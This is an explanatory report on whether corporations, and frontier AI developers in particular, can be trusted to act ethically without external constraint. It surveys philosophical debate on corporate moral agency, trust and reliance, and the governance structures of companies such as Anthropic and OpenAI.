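# Can corporations, and AI companies in particular, be trusted to act ethically without external constraint?

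## What the question asks and whom it concerns

Moral philosophers, legal scholars and economists have long asked whether a corporation can act ethically of its own accord. The question has become a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose models and largely decide for themselves how much care to take with them. One question in the debate is whether a corporation, because it is made up of people, has motives and moral responsibility that an AI system lacks. The other is whether the public can count on for-profit AI developers to behave well when no law, overseer or enforceable commitment makes them.

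Whether a corporation can have motives and moral responsibility is a separate question from whether it will behave well. A person can understand that cheating is wrong and still cheat, and a corporation with real motives and real responsibility might likewise behave badly. One with no conscience might behave well for decades if good behaviour happened to be profitable. Both questions bear on the common argument that AI companies deserve some confidence because people with consciences run them.

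### What a corporation is

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and it continues to exist when its owners sell their shares or die. Lumen Learning's *Characteristics of Corporations* quotes Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who in 1819 described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law."

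Shareholders own the corporation in the sense that they hold shares, which they can sell and which usually carry votes and a claim on the profits. They elect a board of directors, which makes the largest decisions and appoints the senior managers. The managers run the business from day to day, and the staff do most of the work. Shareholders have limited liability, so if the company collapses, or a court orders it to pay more than it has, they lose only what they put into their shares. This lets a company raise money from millions of strangers, but it also means that the owners do not bear the whole cost of a very large harm.

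Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, which can conflict with their own ethical judgment. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that, according to Gadinis, refusing him would have breached their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. The law also allows public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. If Twitter had been one, its directors might have had to consider more than the price.

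### Moral agents, responsibility and motive

A moral agent is something that can understand moral reasons and act on them, and can therefore deserve blame or praise for what it does. An ordinary adult is the standard example, while a flood is not a moral agent, however much damage it does.

The word "responsible" has several senses, and arguments about companies often switch between them. A flood is causally responsible for a house it ruins. Legal responsibility means having to pay or suffer a penalty, and it does not always require fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of parents whom Anglo-American law holds liable for what their young children do. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. Corporations can clearly be responsible in the causal and legal senses. The dispute is over whether they can also deserve blame,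 or whether all the blame belongs to people.

Whether a group can be blamed as a group may depend largely on what kind of group it is. The philosopher Peter French, whose work the encyclopedia describes, distinguished aggregates, which are loose collections of people such as a crowd at a road accident, from conglomerates, which are organisations with procedures for making decisions and admitting members. On his view, if an aggregate does wrong, the blame divides among the people in it. Virginia Held, however, argued in 1970 that a few strangers who come upon an injured man can be responsible as a group for failing to organise themselves to help him, though the encyclopedia disputes this. A conglomerate keeps its identity while its members come and go, and French thought it could bear blame as a group. A business corporation is one of the clearest examples of a conglomerate.

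A motive is the consideration that moves an agent to act. An incentive is a feature of the agent's situation, such as a bonus or a fine, and it becomes a motive only when the agent acts because of it. Two drug companies might recall the same faulty medicine on the same day, one because its board thinks patients might die and the other because its board's lawyers expect lawsuits. Both boards face the same incentives but act from different motives. On a real board, seven directors can vote for a recall for seven different reasons, and it is then unclear what the company's motive was or whether it had one.

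### Relying on a company and trusting it

Relying on a company means predicting how it will behave and planning accordingly, while trusting it means expecting it to act for moral reasons. In everyday speech, people use "trust" for both, and much of their disagreement about AI companies comes from meaning different things by the word.

Reliable conduct and good motives don't always go together. Suppose a town pays a private laboratory to test its drinking water, and a state inspector checks a sample of the results each month. The laboratory reports accurately because it would lose its licence for a false report, so the town is right to rely on it. Then the state abolishes the inspections. If fear of the inspector was the laboratory's only motive, the town no longer has grounds to expect accurate reports, even though nothing inside the laboratory has changed. If the managors had reported accurately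 because families drink the water, they would still have that reason after the inspections ended. But managers who care a great deal about the families may still be so short of money or skill that nobody should count on their results.

The philosophical distinction goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes its central remark that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." A passenger can be annoyed with a lift that stops between floors, but it would be odd to resent it. Resentment, indignation and guilt are what philosophers call reactive attitudes, the responses through which people hold each other and themselves to account. They make sense only towards something that could have taken the other person's interests seriously. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many later writers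 kept Baier's idea of betrayal and forgot her milder idea of being let down. Few customers are close enough to a company for "betrayal" to be the right word, but a company that breaks its word about safety has still let them down, which is more than failing to act as they predicted.

Trust in this sense can conflict with supervision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says trust requires being vulnerable to the other party and relying on them to be both competent and willing. On this view, people who monitor and constrain someone so closely that he has no chance to prove himself may rely on him, but they do not trust him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether trust fails once vigilance passes some threshold.

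A strict and well-enforced law can make a company's behaviour predictable without making the company trustworthy, and the public may reasonably be content with predictability. As enforcement weakens, predictions of good behaviour have to rely more on the motives of the company or the people in it. Trust in the full sense also requires someone to trust. If a corporation cannot respond to moral reasons, trusting it can only be a loose way of trusting the people who currently run it, and they may leave.

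### Degrees of constraint

The constraints on companies vary widely in strength. A useful way to rank them is to ask who could enforce each one and what the company would have to do to escape it.

The lowest level of constraint is pure discretion, where the company does as it likes and nobody can reward or punish the choice. The nearest real cases are single decisions that no law governs. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has declined to build image and video generators, which it describes as commercially attractive, to save computing power for research and safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the statement from the company's share prospectus. Anthropic could reverse that decision at any time, but its discretion is not quite pure because its customers and investors may care about the choice.

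Market pressure comes from customers, investors, lenders and staff, who can withhold their money or labour from a company whose conduct they dislike. This can hurt the company but cannot compel it to change. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at the annual meetings of Meta, the owner of Facebook, and according to The Straits Times the company pushed back. Market pressure can also work against good conduct. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, asks in the ABC News report whether American developers will reconsider their models' guardrails as competition grows, including from open Chinese models with fewer limits on what they answer.

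A company can go further and make a promise that it remains free to revise. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, where it had no legal force. More recently, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary over training and releasing its models to be confident they were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The embarrassment of publicly breaking such a promise gives it some weight, but the company decides what counts as keeping it.

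Some promises give another party the power to enforce them. An ordinary contract does this because the other side can go to court. The 2025 reorganisation of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a less ordinary example. It gave OpenAI's nonprofit parent the power to halt the release of a model, and it required directors to put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security. This description comes from the *November update* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose and so has little reason to flatter the company.

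Law is at the top because the company did not choose it and cannot revise it, and the state enforces it. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, states on its cover that the company may not sell the shares until the filing takes effect, and that anyone who claims the regulator has approved them commits a criminal offence. Legal exposure can also make a company act when persuasion has not. Meta resisted its activist shareholders for years, but in August 2026 it agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion over children's safety.

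A company acts "without external constraint" when nobody outside it can enforce a limit on what it does. This covers companies acting at their own discretion, under market pressure, or under promises they can revise. Market pressure is included, although it comes from outside, because customers who leave can make a decision less profitable but cannot forbid it. Promises that a parent body or a board of trustees can enforce are harder to classify. A limit that a company sets through its own charter, ownership, board or published policy is a self-imposed constraint, and it becomes an external one only to the extent that the enforcer is independent of the company.

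No company acts entirely at its own discretion. Every company needs customers, workers and suppliers, and a corporation could not exist without the law that creates it. A company is also more constrained in some decisions than in others. On the day of its listing, Anthropic was responsible under securities law for the accuracy of its prospectus, but only its own promises constrained how fast it would train new models.

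### The companies and their legal forms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. This report mainly concerns five American developers, which differ considerably in legal form as of December 2026.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot outvote the trust or the co-founders.

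OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains. Its shares are not publicly traded. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman, the chief executive, ruled out going public that year because, he said, safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) had to come first.

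Alphabet and Meta are conventional listed corporations. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind, and Meta develops its models in-house. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is an acquired unit of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s Massive $852 Billion IPO Ambition Turns Up the Heat* (2026). SpaceX went public in June 2026, in an offering that concentrated power in Musk's hands.

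### The positions in dispute

The main positions answer different parts of the problem, and a person can hold more than one of them. Two concern responsibility:

- The corporation itself is responsible, because an organisation with its own decision procedures can act for reasons and deserve blame as a group.
- Only its people are responsible, because individual human beings alone can be moral agents, and talk of a guilty company is shorthand for what some of them did.

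The other three concern conduct:

- Reputation and mission suffice, because a company that behaves badly loses customers, staff and investors, and because some companies sincerely want to do good.
- Competition defeats good intentions, because a careful company loses ground to careless rivals while outsiders pay for much of the harm.
- Companies can bind themselves, because founders can write a purpose into the charter and give independent people the power to defend it when it becomes expensive.

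## The view that a corporation is itself a responsible moral agent

Several philosophers argue that a business corporation can itself be a moral agent, so people can rightly blame the company as well as the individuals in it. They argue that an organisation's decision procedures, rather than a soul or a hidden mind, can give it beliefs, aims and actions of its own, which make it an agent, and that some such agents can also recognise moral reasons and act on them.

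### How individual acts become corporate acts

Peter French gave the argument its modern form in his 1979 paper *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. A company can act only when people act, so French had to explain what makes an event the company's act as well as the act of its staff. His answer was the corporation's internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which fixes who reports to whom and who may decide what, and rules about procedure and company policy for recognising when a decision counts as the company's.

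French imagined three executives of Gulf Oil deciding whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Junior staff write reports, which the executives read before voting to join. The vote can be described as three people expressing a preference, but it is also Gulf Oil's decision, because the company's organization chart gives these three the authority to decide and joining the cartel fits its established policy. Each executive may have private reasons for his vote, but the company's reason for joining comes from its policy and procedures.

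The structure also separates what a company does from what people merely do at work. If a warehouse clerk steals stock, the theft is not the company's act, because no company rule makes it one. But if sales staff mislead customers under a policy that the board approved, the company has misled them. A harder case is a company that forbids misleading sales in its handbook but sets targets that staff can meet only by misleading people. If "policy" meant the handbook, the company would be innocent, so French's test works only if "policy" means the rules that staff actually follow.

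### What makes something an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the most detailed version of the view in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, which begins with an account of agents in general. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to achieve those goals.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit imagines a robot on a table strewn with bottles. Whenever a bottle is lying on its side, the robot goes to it and sets it upright. It can mistake a photograph for a fallen bottle, and it may knock a bottle off the table, but in normal conditions it does the job reliably. Pettit thinks this is enough to make the robot a very simple agent. A company meets the same standard if it keeps to certain goals, gathers information about its markets and changes its plans when the information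 changes.

The standard is low, and List accepts that even a thermostat meets it. He also argues that companies' agency is more than a figure of speech. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing to them beliefs about the market and a goal of profit. When scientists cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, that is, in his view, at least a provisional reason to think the thing has that property.

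Some writers reply that a company is only a web of contracts, much like a market, and is no more an agent than a market is. Pettit answers that trees and animals both consist of cells, but only animals are agents. A company has a central structure for making decisions, which a market lacks. This doesn't show that a company is a moral agent, because a system can control an outcome, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a house, without being morally responsible for it.

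### Why a board cannot simply follow the majority

List and Pettit use a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma to answer a sceptic who accepts that companies are agents of this thin kind but thinks a company's beliefs are just whatever most of its directors believe.

Suppose three directors of an AI company must decide whether to release a new model. They have agreed to release it only if it was tested adequately and its safeguards hold. They vote as follows:

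| | The model was tested adequately | The safeguards hold | Release the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. Director A thinks the model meets both requirements and favours release, while B and C each think it fails a different one and oppose release. But the board's majority positions are inconsistent, because it holds by two votes to one that the testing was adequate, that the safeguards hold, and that it should not release the model.

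The board therefore has to overrule a majority on at least one question. It could follow what List calls the premise-based procedure, in which its votes on testing and safeguards decide the matter, and release the model. It could instead let the vote on release stand and give up its view that the model met both requirements. Pettit describes a third method, the straw vote, in which members check after each vote whether the result is consistent with their earlier decisions and look for a compromise if it is not.

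The difficulty is general. List points to a result that a democratically organised group cannot always follow the majority on each of several logically connected questions and still hold consistent views. On Pettit's reading, Thomas Hobbes thought that a group governed by majority vote had no mind of its own and took its views from a mechanical procedure. Pettit replies that no mechanical procedure is enough, because the members have to notice inconsistencies and correct them. In doing so they make up the group's mind, and its view may differ from what most of them think.

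The voting result is solid, but it shows only that nobody can work out a board's position just by counting its members' opinions. To treat that position as a belief held by the company, and so to say the company has a "mind", we must also accept the earlier, undemanding account of what an agent is.

Pettit also makes an exception for organisations that a single dictatorial leader speaks for, because they express the leader's mind and have none of their own. This exception matters for some AI developers. To the extent that Elon Musk alone decides what SpaceX does, blaming SpaceX comes close to blaming Musk.

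### Who is responsible for the result

Suppose the board uses the premise-based procedure and releases the model, which then causes serious harm. Director A wanted the release but could not have approved it alone. Directors B and C opposed it, but the release needed B's vote on testing and C's vote on safeguards.

The case is more extreme if the board also requires that it could withdraw the model quickly in an emergency, and each director doubts a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement then passes by two votes to one, and the board releases a model that all three directors think it should hold back. If people are to blame only for outcomes they voted for, nobody is to blame for the release. List describes the same voting pattern in a court of three judges, which would find a defendant liable for breach of contract although no judge thinks he is liable.

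Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which occurs when individuals can bear less blame for a harm than seems due. The size of the gap depends on the test for individual blame, and blaming only those who voted for the outcome is a narrow test. If three directors can see that they are about to do something none of them believes in, they are arguably to blame for not reopening the question.

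In large organisations, though, people often cannot see the whole decision. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An official inquiry found that its operator, Townsend Thoresen, was extremely sloppy and had very poor safety standards. Even so, as List recounts, no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the deaths, and the law treated the sinking almost like a natural disaster.

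Pettit thinks gaps like this are dangerous as well as unsatisfying. Employees who contribute to a harm often have fair excuses, such as not knowing the consequences, following long-standing practice, or fearing for their jobs. If people accept those excuses and also refuse to blame the company, he argues, others can form companies to do profitable harm with little risk of blame.

A company isn't necessarily to blame whenever individuals are not, as List himself says. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong. The crowd is too disorganised to be an agent, so there is no one to blame. Perhaps no one was to blame for the ferry disaster either. To blame the ferry company, its critics have to show that it was the kind of thing that can bear blame.

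List and Pettit set three conditions for this, which Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, lays out:

- The agent faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad.
- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options morally.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

The board deciding on a release faces a significant choice. List sees no reason why a company should be worse placed than a person to learn how its actions will affect others. An AI developer that tests its own models is often better placed to learn this than anyone outside. He argues that a company has control if it could have done otherwise and its own decision made the difference. A company meets both conditions if its board considered delaying a release and rejected the idea. If an engineer uploaded the model by mistake, the company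 would not have chosen to release it, though people might still blame the company for careless procedures.

List and Pettit both say that individuals remain responsible for their own parts in what a company does, even when the company itself is also to blame. List includes the managers who carry out a decision, the directors and shareholders who authorise it, and the founders who designed the organisation. But he says their shares of responsibility need not add up to the company's.

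### Promises and moral judgement

Moral understanding is the hardest condition for a company to meet. Pettit argues that companies can meet it, based on how they use words. He calls an agent conversable if it can use words to make up its mind in response to reasons and to make commitments to others.

His argument depends on the difference between reporting an attitude and avowing it. A woman who says "I'll be at the party" is normally avowing an intention, not predicting her own behaviour as an observer might. If she stays at home, she can say that she changed her mind, but she cannot plausibly say that she misread her own intentions. If she promised to come, she has also given up the excuse of changing her mind. Because she has fewer excuses, she has more to lose by breaking her word, and other people have more reason to believe her.

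Companies commit themselves in the same way, through the people they authorise to speak for them. When a company's officers sign a loan agreement, shareholders cannot later claim that the officers were mistaken about whether the company intended to repay. Similarly, when Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to pressure, he was committing the company, not guessing at the opinions of its staff. Anthropic may change its mind, but it can hardly say that its chief executive misjudged its intentions.

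Pettit concludes that companies are persons in a limited sense, since they can speak for themselves and bind themselves, although they lack the moral standing of human beings. The idea dates back to at least 1246, when Pope Innocent IV described the corporate body as a *persona ficta*, a fabricated person. He held that a body such as the University of Paris had no immortal soul and that the Church could not excommunicate it, but lawyers argued that it could still face ordinary penalties.

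Boards discuss whether a product is too dangerous to sell, take advice about it and sometimes change their plans as a result, which is evidence that companies can make moral judgements. Pettit offers a weaker argument for the same conclusion. He imagines a carmaker saying that it cannot tell whether it is wrong to hide a fatal design flaw, and argues that to say this the company would need the concepts of right and wrong, and therefore the very ability it denies having. This does not follow, because a colour-blind man can say, truthfully and without contradiction, that he cannot tell red from green.

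Pettit has a stronger answer to a carmaker that knows hiding the flaw is wrong but claims it cannot stop its employees from doing so. He argues that such a company can usually set up better supervision, and that a company able to give itself the ability to act on its judgements already has that ability in the sense that matters for responsibility. Lack of time to improve supervision might excuse a first or second failure, but not years of failures.

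### Whether a company can feel guilt

People address companies as if they could answer for themselves. In April 2017, United Airlines had David Dao, a 69-year-old physician, forcibly removed from a flight, and he was seriously injured. The airline first tried to blame him, and the public grew angrier. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm use the case in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* to argue that moral agency depends partly on how an agent responds to complaints. Victims of a hurricane may be furious with it, but they cannot start a conversation with it. Morrison and colleagues leave open whether any company meets their standard.

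Many philosophers think a full moral agent must also be capable of reactive attitudes, above all guilt and indignation. This looks like a serious obstacle to corporate moral agency, because guilt seems to be a feeling and a company has no nervous system. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) argue that a company can have states similar enough to guilt and indignation to satisfy the requirements of moral agency.

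Björnsson and Hess define a mental state by what it does, then ask whether a company could contain something that does the same. They start with belief and desire, using the example of Acme, an imaginary small maker of industrial chemicals committed to being profitable and environmentally responsible. Acme's directors vote on a new product by reasoning from those commitments, whatever they personally prefer. Its staff then carry out the plan, including those who dislike it or have never thought about it. Because the commitments guide what Acme does regardless of its members' private views, they regard them as Acme's own equivalents of beliefs and desires.

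Guilt can be treated the same way. Altner describes guilt as directing a person's attention to those she has harmed and moving her to make amends. A company with an equivalent state would recognise that it had done wrong and, for that reason, seek out the people it had harmed, compensate them and change the procedures that led to the harm. A payment made only to end a lawsuit would not count.

Altner's example of a corporate apology shows why it can matter more whether the company is sorry than whether its spokesman is. After Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone, three American newspapers printed a letter, signed by an executive named Gregory Lee, in which the company said it was "truly sorry". But Lee may never have worked on the phone's design, and his personal sorrow would mean little if it had no effect on what Samsung did next.

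Björnsson and Hess conclude that if companies can have the equivalents of beliefs and desires, they can have the equivalent of guilt too. They recognise that some readers will find this absurd and will conclude that moral agency requires more than these functional equivalents. Anyone who thinks guilt has to hurt will probably agree with those readers. List thinks companies can be moral agents even though they have no conscious experience, and he also extends his account of agency to AI systems.

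### Companies built to value one thing

Altner raises a different objection, about what companies are for. People usually create an organisation for a purpose, and some purposes are so central that the organisation would become something else without them. A football club that stopped aiming to play football would no longer be a football club. If a company's defining purpose were to make as much profit as possible, it could understand and discuss moral reasons, but it would choose profit whenever the two conflicted.

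Altner calls such an organisation a "one-dimensional valuer". He argues that it could meet List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility without being a full moral agent, because moral reasons could never move it to give up its main aim. People could call it greedy or cruel and threaten it with penalties, but it would be pointless to reproach it in the hope that it would see it had done wrong and change for that reason.

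The philosopher Frank Hindriks had already argued that an organisation could be rational in List and Pettit's sense but incapable of moral deliberation. His remedy was for its members to share emotions such as guilt and indignation. Altner instead attributes the problem to the organisation's ends. If profit must always come first, it is hard to see how the members' guilt could change the company's decisions.

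The objection is strong against a company that must maximise profit, but much weaker against one that only has to make some profit. Altner himself describes an oil company that can drill in a desert, where the environmental risk is low, or off the coast of Brazil, where both the risk and the potential profit are high. A company that maximises profit has a reason to drill in both places. One that aims only to earn money by selling oil can decline to drill off Brazil for moral reasons and still be an oil company.

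Real companies differ in this respect. The duties that would have obliged Twitter's directors to accept Musk's price pushed them towards valuing only money, at least in that decision. The directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal duty to weigh something else too. *Corporate Moral Credit* allows for mixed motives, so a company can care about its profits and competitive position and still act from motives that merit praise.

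The Acme example tests how far this reply goes. Björnsson and Hess say they would not be surprised if Acme watered down its environmental commitment once the clean version of a product became wildly expensive. That alone would not make Acme a one-dimensional valuer, since decent people also abandon good causes when the cost is ruinous. But if Acme gave way every time the clean version cost slightly more, its environmental commitment would have no effect on its decisions.

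The best reply to the objection is therefore that it applies to some companies and not to others. List says that an organisation's ability to make moral judgements and follow them depends entirely on how people design it. He suggests that the law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show that they have suitable procedures before they receive a charter or licence. Under this proposal, Townsend Thoresen should not have had permission to run a ferry if it was incapable of bearing responsibility.

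### Capacity and disposition

Even if all these arguments succeed, they show only that a company can respond to moral reasons, not that it will. Pettit's account depends on this difference, because blaming an agent means saying that it had the capacity to do the right thing and failed to use it.

Outsiders therefore need evidence about what motivates a particular company. *Corporate Sincerity* counts a company as sincere in expressing a value when that value guides what the company says or does. An AI developer that publishes a commitment to safety is sincere if the commitment shapes its decisions, but not if its commercial plans alone would have led to the same decisions. The most informative cases are conflicts between safety and profit, such as when a model is ready to sell but the safety team wants another three months.

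Pettit's theory also gives little support for relying on companies' consciences alone. He defends blame as a practice that makes good conduct more likely by penalizing failure, even if only through the loss of other people's approval and cooperation. Blame can have that effect on a company only if outsiders find out what it did and can withhold something it wants.

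## The view that only the people in a corporation are responsible

Individualists about responsibility accept that companies can owe damages, but they think only human beings can deserve blame. On their view, a company is guilty only in the sense that some of the people who work there, or used to, did something wrong.

### Intentions and bodies

Manuel Velasquez gave the classic statement of this view in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), four years after French's paper. He argues that responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever originated it. To originate an act, an agent must form the intention or plan to bring it about, perhaps with other people's help, and must carry out the plan by moving a body under his or her direct control. A company can do neither, because it has no mind in which to form an intention and no body to move. When Gulf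 Oil joins a cartel, its executives form the plan and sign the papers, so they are responsible for the act.

The condition about bodies is hard to defend. A completely paralysed woman who sent a libellous email through a brain implant would be responsible for it, even though she hadn't moved. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a company has no mind.

Hasnas (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander* that French came to accept that companies cannot literally desire or believe anything. French argued instead that to intend something is to plan it, and that companies obviously make plans. Velasquez replied in 2003 that people attribute intentions to companies only by analogy with their own, and that no set of procedures can turn a metaphorical intention into a real one. He thought a real intention must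 be something that can be present in a single conscious mind.

Even if a corporation has real intentions, that might not make it a moral agent. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* gives the examples of a chess computer that "intends" to answer an opening move and an apple tree that blossoms in late autumn because someone has lit a small fire under it and it "thinks" spring has come. Neither is a moral agent, and a robot programmed with moral rules would not be one either, because it would not be regulating its own conduct. This is a good objection to French's first paper, which moved too quickly from intention to moral personhood, but it is weaker against later accounts. Thomas Donaldson argued in 1982 that a corporate moral agent must be able to use moral reasons and to control its own policies and rules. A board that rewrites its rules after an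 accident is doing something the robot cannot do.

Hasnas doubts that a company is a definite enough thing to have any of these abilities. He compares it to the White House and the New York Knicks, whose names stand for shifting networks of people. Fans can say the Knicks play lousy defence without believing that the team is itself a player. He thinks philosophers who ask whether a company can form intentions have forgotten that they were using a figure of speech.

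### Whether blame requires feeling

Amy Sepinwall, of the University of Pennsylvania, argues that blame makes sense only if its target can feel it. In *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* (2015), she treats consciousness, which she says companies lack, as a minimum requirement for moral agency. She draws on John Locke's idea that people can be blameworthy only for past acts they recognize as their own, which requires self-consciousness.

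Björnsson and Hess would answer that a company needs only a state that functions as guilt does. Rich (2016) goes further in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, arguing that companies really are emotional entities.

In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler argues that companies lack a psychology like a human being's, because anything with such a psychology deserves an important kind of moral concern and companies do not deserve it. In one example, a president has to settle a wage dispute. Workers want a 5% rise, while their employers want to keep the money to invest. Her advisers tell her that either outcome would satisfy the same amount of desire and that nothing else important depends on the choice. Leffler thinks it obvious that the workers' desires matter more. Similarly, a government may break up a coal company that pollutes and spreads misinformation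 about the climate, but it may not mutilate a motorist who does the same damage.

Leffler's explanation is that companies have no conscious experience. On this account, they are what philosophers call zombies, imaginary beings that function just like people but experience nothing, and they only mimic beliefs and desires. The inference from having no experience to having no real beliefs or desires depends on the disputed premise that a real mental state must be one its owner could experience. Anyone who defines beliefs by their function, as List and Pettit more or less do, will reject that premise.

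Leffler's argument is mainly about whether people can wrong a company, and Leffler allows that a zombie might still have the control and knowledge that blame requires. But actual companies need not have them, and many may not. Blaming such a company can still be useful as a bluff, in the way that a parent scolds a small child for eating a sweet she could not resist, hoping she will learn. The managers who hear the criticism may set up an office to examine past mistakes. Pettit also values blame for improving conduct, but he thinks the company deserves it.

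### Whether a large company holds together as an agent

Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, concedes much more to the other side. He accepts that groups can be agents, but he denies that a massive company is one in the cases that matter most, those of serious wrongdoing. His main example is Volkswagen. Under the direction of management, its engineers built devices that made diesel cars appear to emit less toxic gas during official tests. His argument has four steps:

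1. Blaming the company adds something to blaming its managers only if the company consists of more than its managers, so it must include ordinary employees.
2. A person is part of a group agent only if her will connects in the right way with the group's plans.
3. Most employees of a large company have no such connection with its serious wrongdoing, because nobody consulted or told them about it and they agreed only to do their own jobs.
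4. The agent that did wrong is therefore, at most, a group of managers and the people they enlisted.

Strudler imagines three pirates who seize a ship, enslave the crew and agree to sail south. One pirate turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. The three pirates turn the ship, but it would be odd to say that everyone on board does. Strudler thinks a worker who fitted windscreens at Volkswagen had as little to do with the emissions fraud as the crew had to do with the change of course.

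Strudler then looks for something that might make the windscreen fitter part of the agent. Pettit says that employees commit themselves to stand behind what the company's spokesmen say. Strudler objects that an electrician has agreed only to do electrical work, not to clean the toilets, let alone to support a secret fraud. French relies on employment together with the organisation chart. Strudler replies with the example of Gustav, who trims Volkswagen's trees as an employee, loses his job, and comes back to trim the same trees as a contractor. It seems arbitrary to say that the trimming is no longer Volkswagen's act. Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on shared intention, counts the people who make an organisation's rules and those who cooperate with them as its members. Strudler answers that Gustav the contractor cooperates about as much as the man who installs the seats.

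A defender of corporate agency can best challenge the first step of this argument. The company might be distinct from its managers because it is the organisation through which they decide, with its roles, targets and habits, and not because it includes the electrician. Suppose Volkswagen had dismissed every manager who knew of the fraud but kept the targets that had made cheating attractive. Blaming the dismissed managers would overlook the targets, which were part of what was wrong and would still be in place for the next managers.

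The second step is also open to doubt, since an agent may not need every part of itself to join in each decision. A woman's feet, for example, play no part in her decision to emigrate. Strudler could fairly reply that feet, unlike electricians, have no wills of their own. He also argues that a structure on paper binds nobody. In his example, he draws up a chart that gives roles to himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, then sprays graffiti on Pasadena City Hall under its authority. The three of them would not have done it together. But this shows only that a sham chart is not enough, whereas thousands of people actually worked under Volkswagen's.

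The argument is weak against a small company where everyone takes part in important decisions. An AI laboratory whose whole staff debates each release might be a group agent even by Strudler's standards, but it could stop being one as it hires people who only maintain servers or sell subscriptions.

### When each person knew only a part

The individualist view is easy to apply to Volkswagen, because some people there knew what they were doing. It is harder to apply when many people each contributed a little and nobody saw the whole, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

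The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is one of these. The ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and the sea flooded the car deck. The official inquiry found failures by both the crew and the company. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was on the car deck but did not think closing them was part of his duties. The officer in charge of loading had to make sure the doors were closed, but he also had to be on the bridge for departure, and he left the deck believing he had seen the assistant bosun coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company's standing orders allowed him to assume the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem. Captains in the fleet had asked for warning lights to show whether the doors were open, but managers ashore had rejected the request.

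Each of these people could point to someone else who should have caught the mistake. The assistant bosun was at fault for sleeping through the call to stations, but on a better-run ship that would have led to a reprimand rather than a disaster. It also matters that the central failure was an omission, because Velasquez's two conditions apply to deliberate acts, and nobody planned to sail with the doors open.

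Individualists start with the managers, who gave one officer duties in two places at once and refused the lights. On this view, faults in the way an organisation works are the faults of the people who designed it or who could have changed it and did not. Salviato distinguishes a person's direct involvement in wrongdoing from her structural responsibility for how the company is organised, which can be great even for a director who has never set foot on a ferry.

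Hasnas applies the same idea to corporate culture. The energy company Enron ranked its traders by how much money they brought in, gave large bonuses to those at the top and dismissed the bottom 10 to 15%. This encouraged traders to ignore legal and ethical limits. Hasnas accepts the statement that Enron was partly to blame, provided it means that Enron's managers failed in their moral duty to maintain an ethical culture.

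Individualists can also answer the voting puzzle in which a board approves a release that most of its directors oppose. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that members control a group's attitudes because they can vote strategically. In the earlier example, Director B could have blocked the release by voting that the testing was inadequate, though she would have had to misstate her opinion on the testing and guess how her colleagues would vote. This reply suits a board of three people who know what is at stake, but it hardly applies to a ferry crew who never voted on anything.

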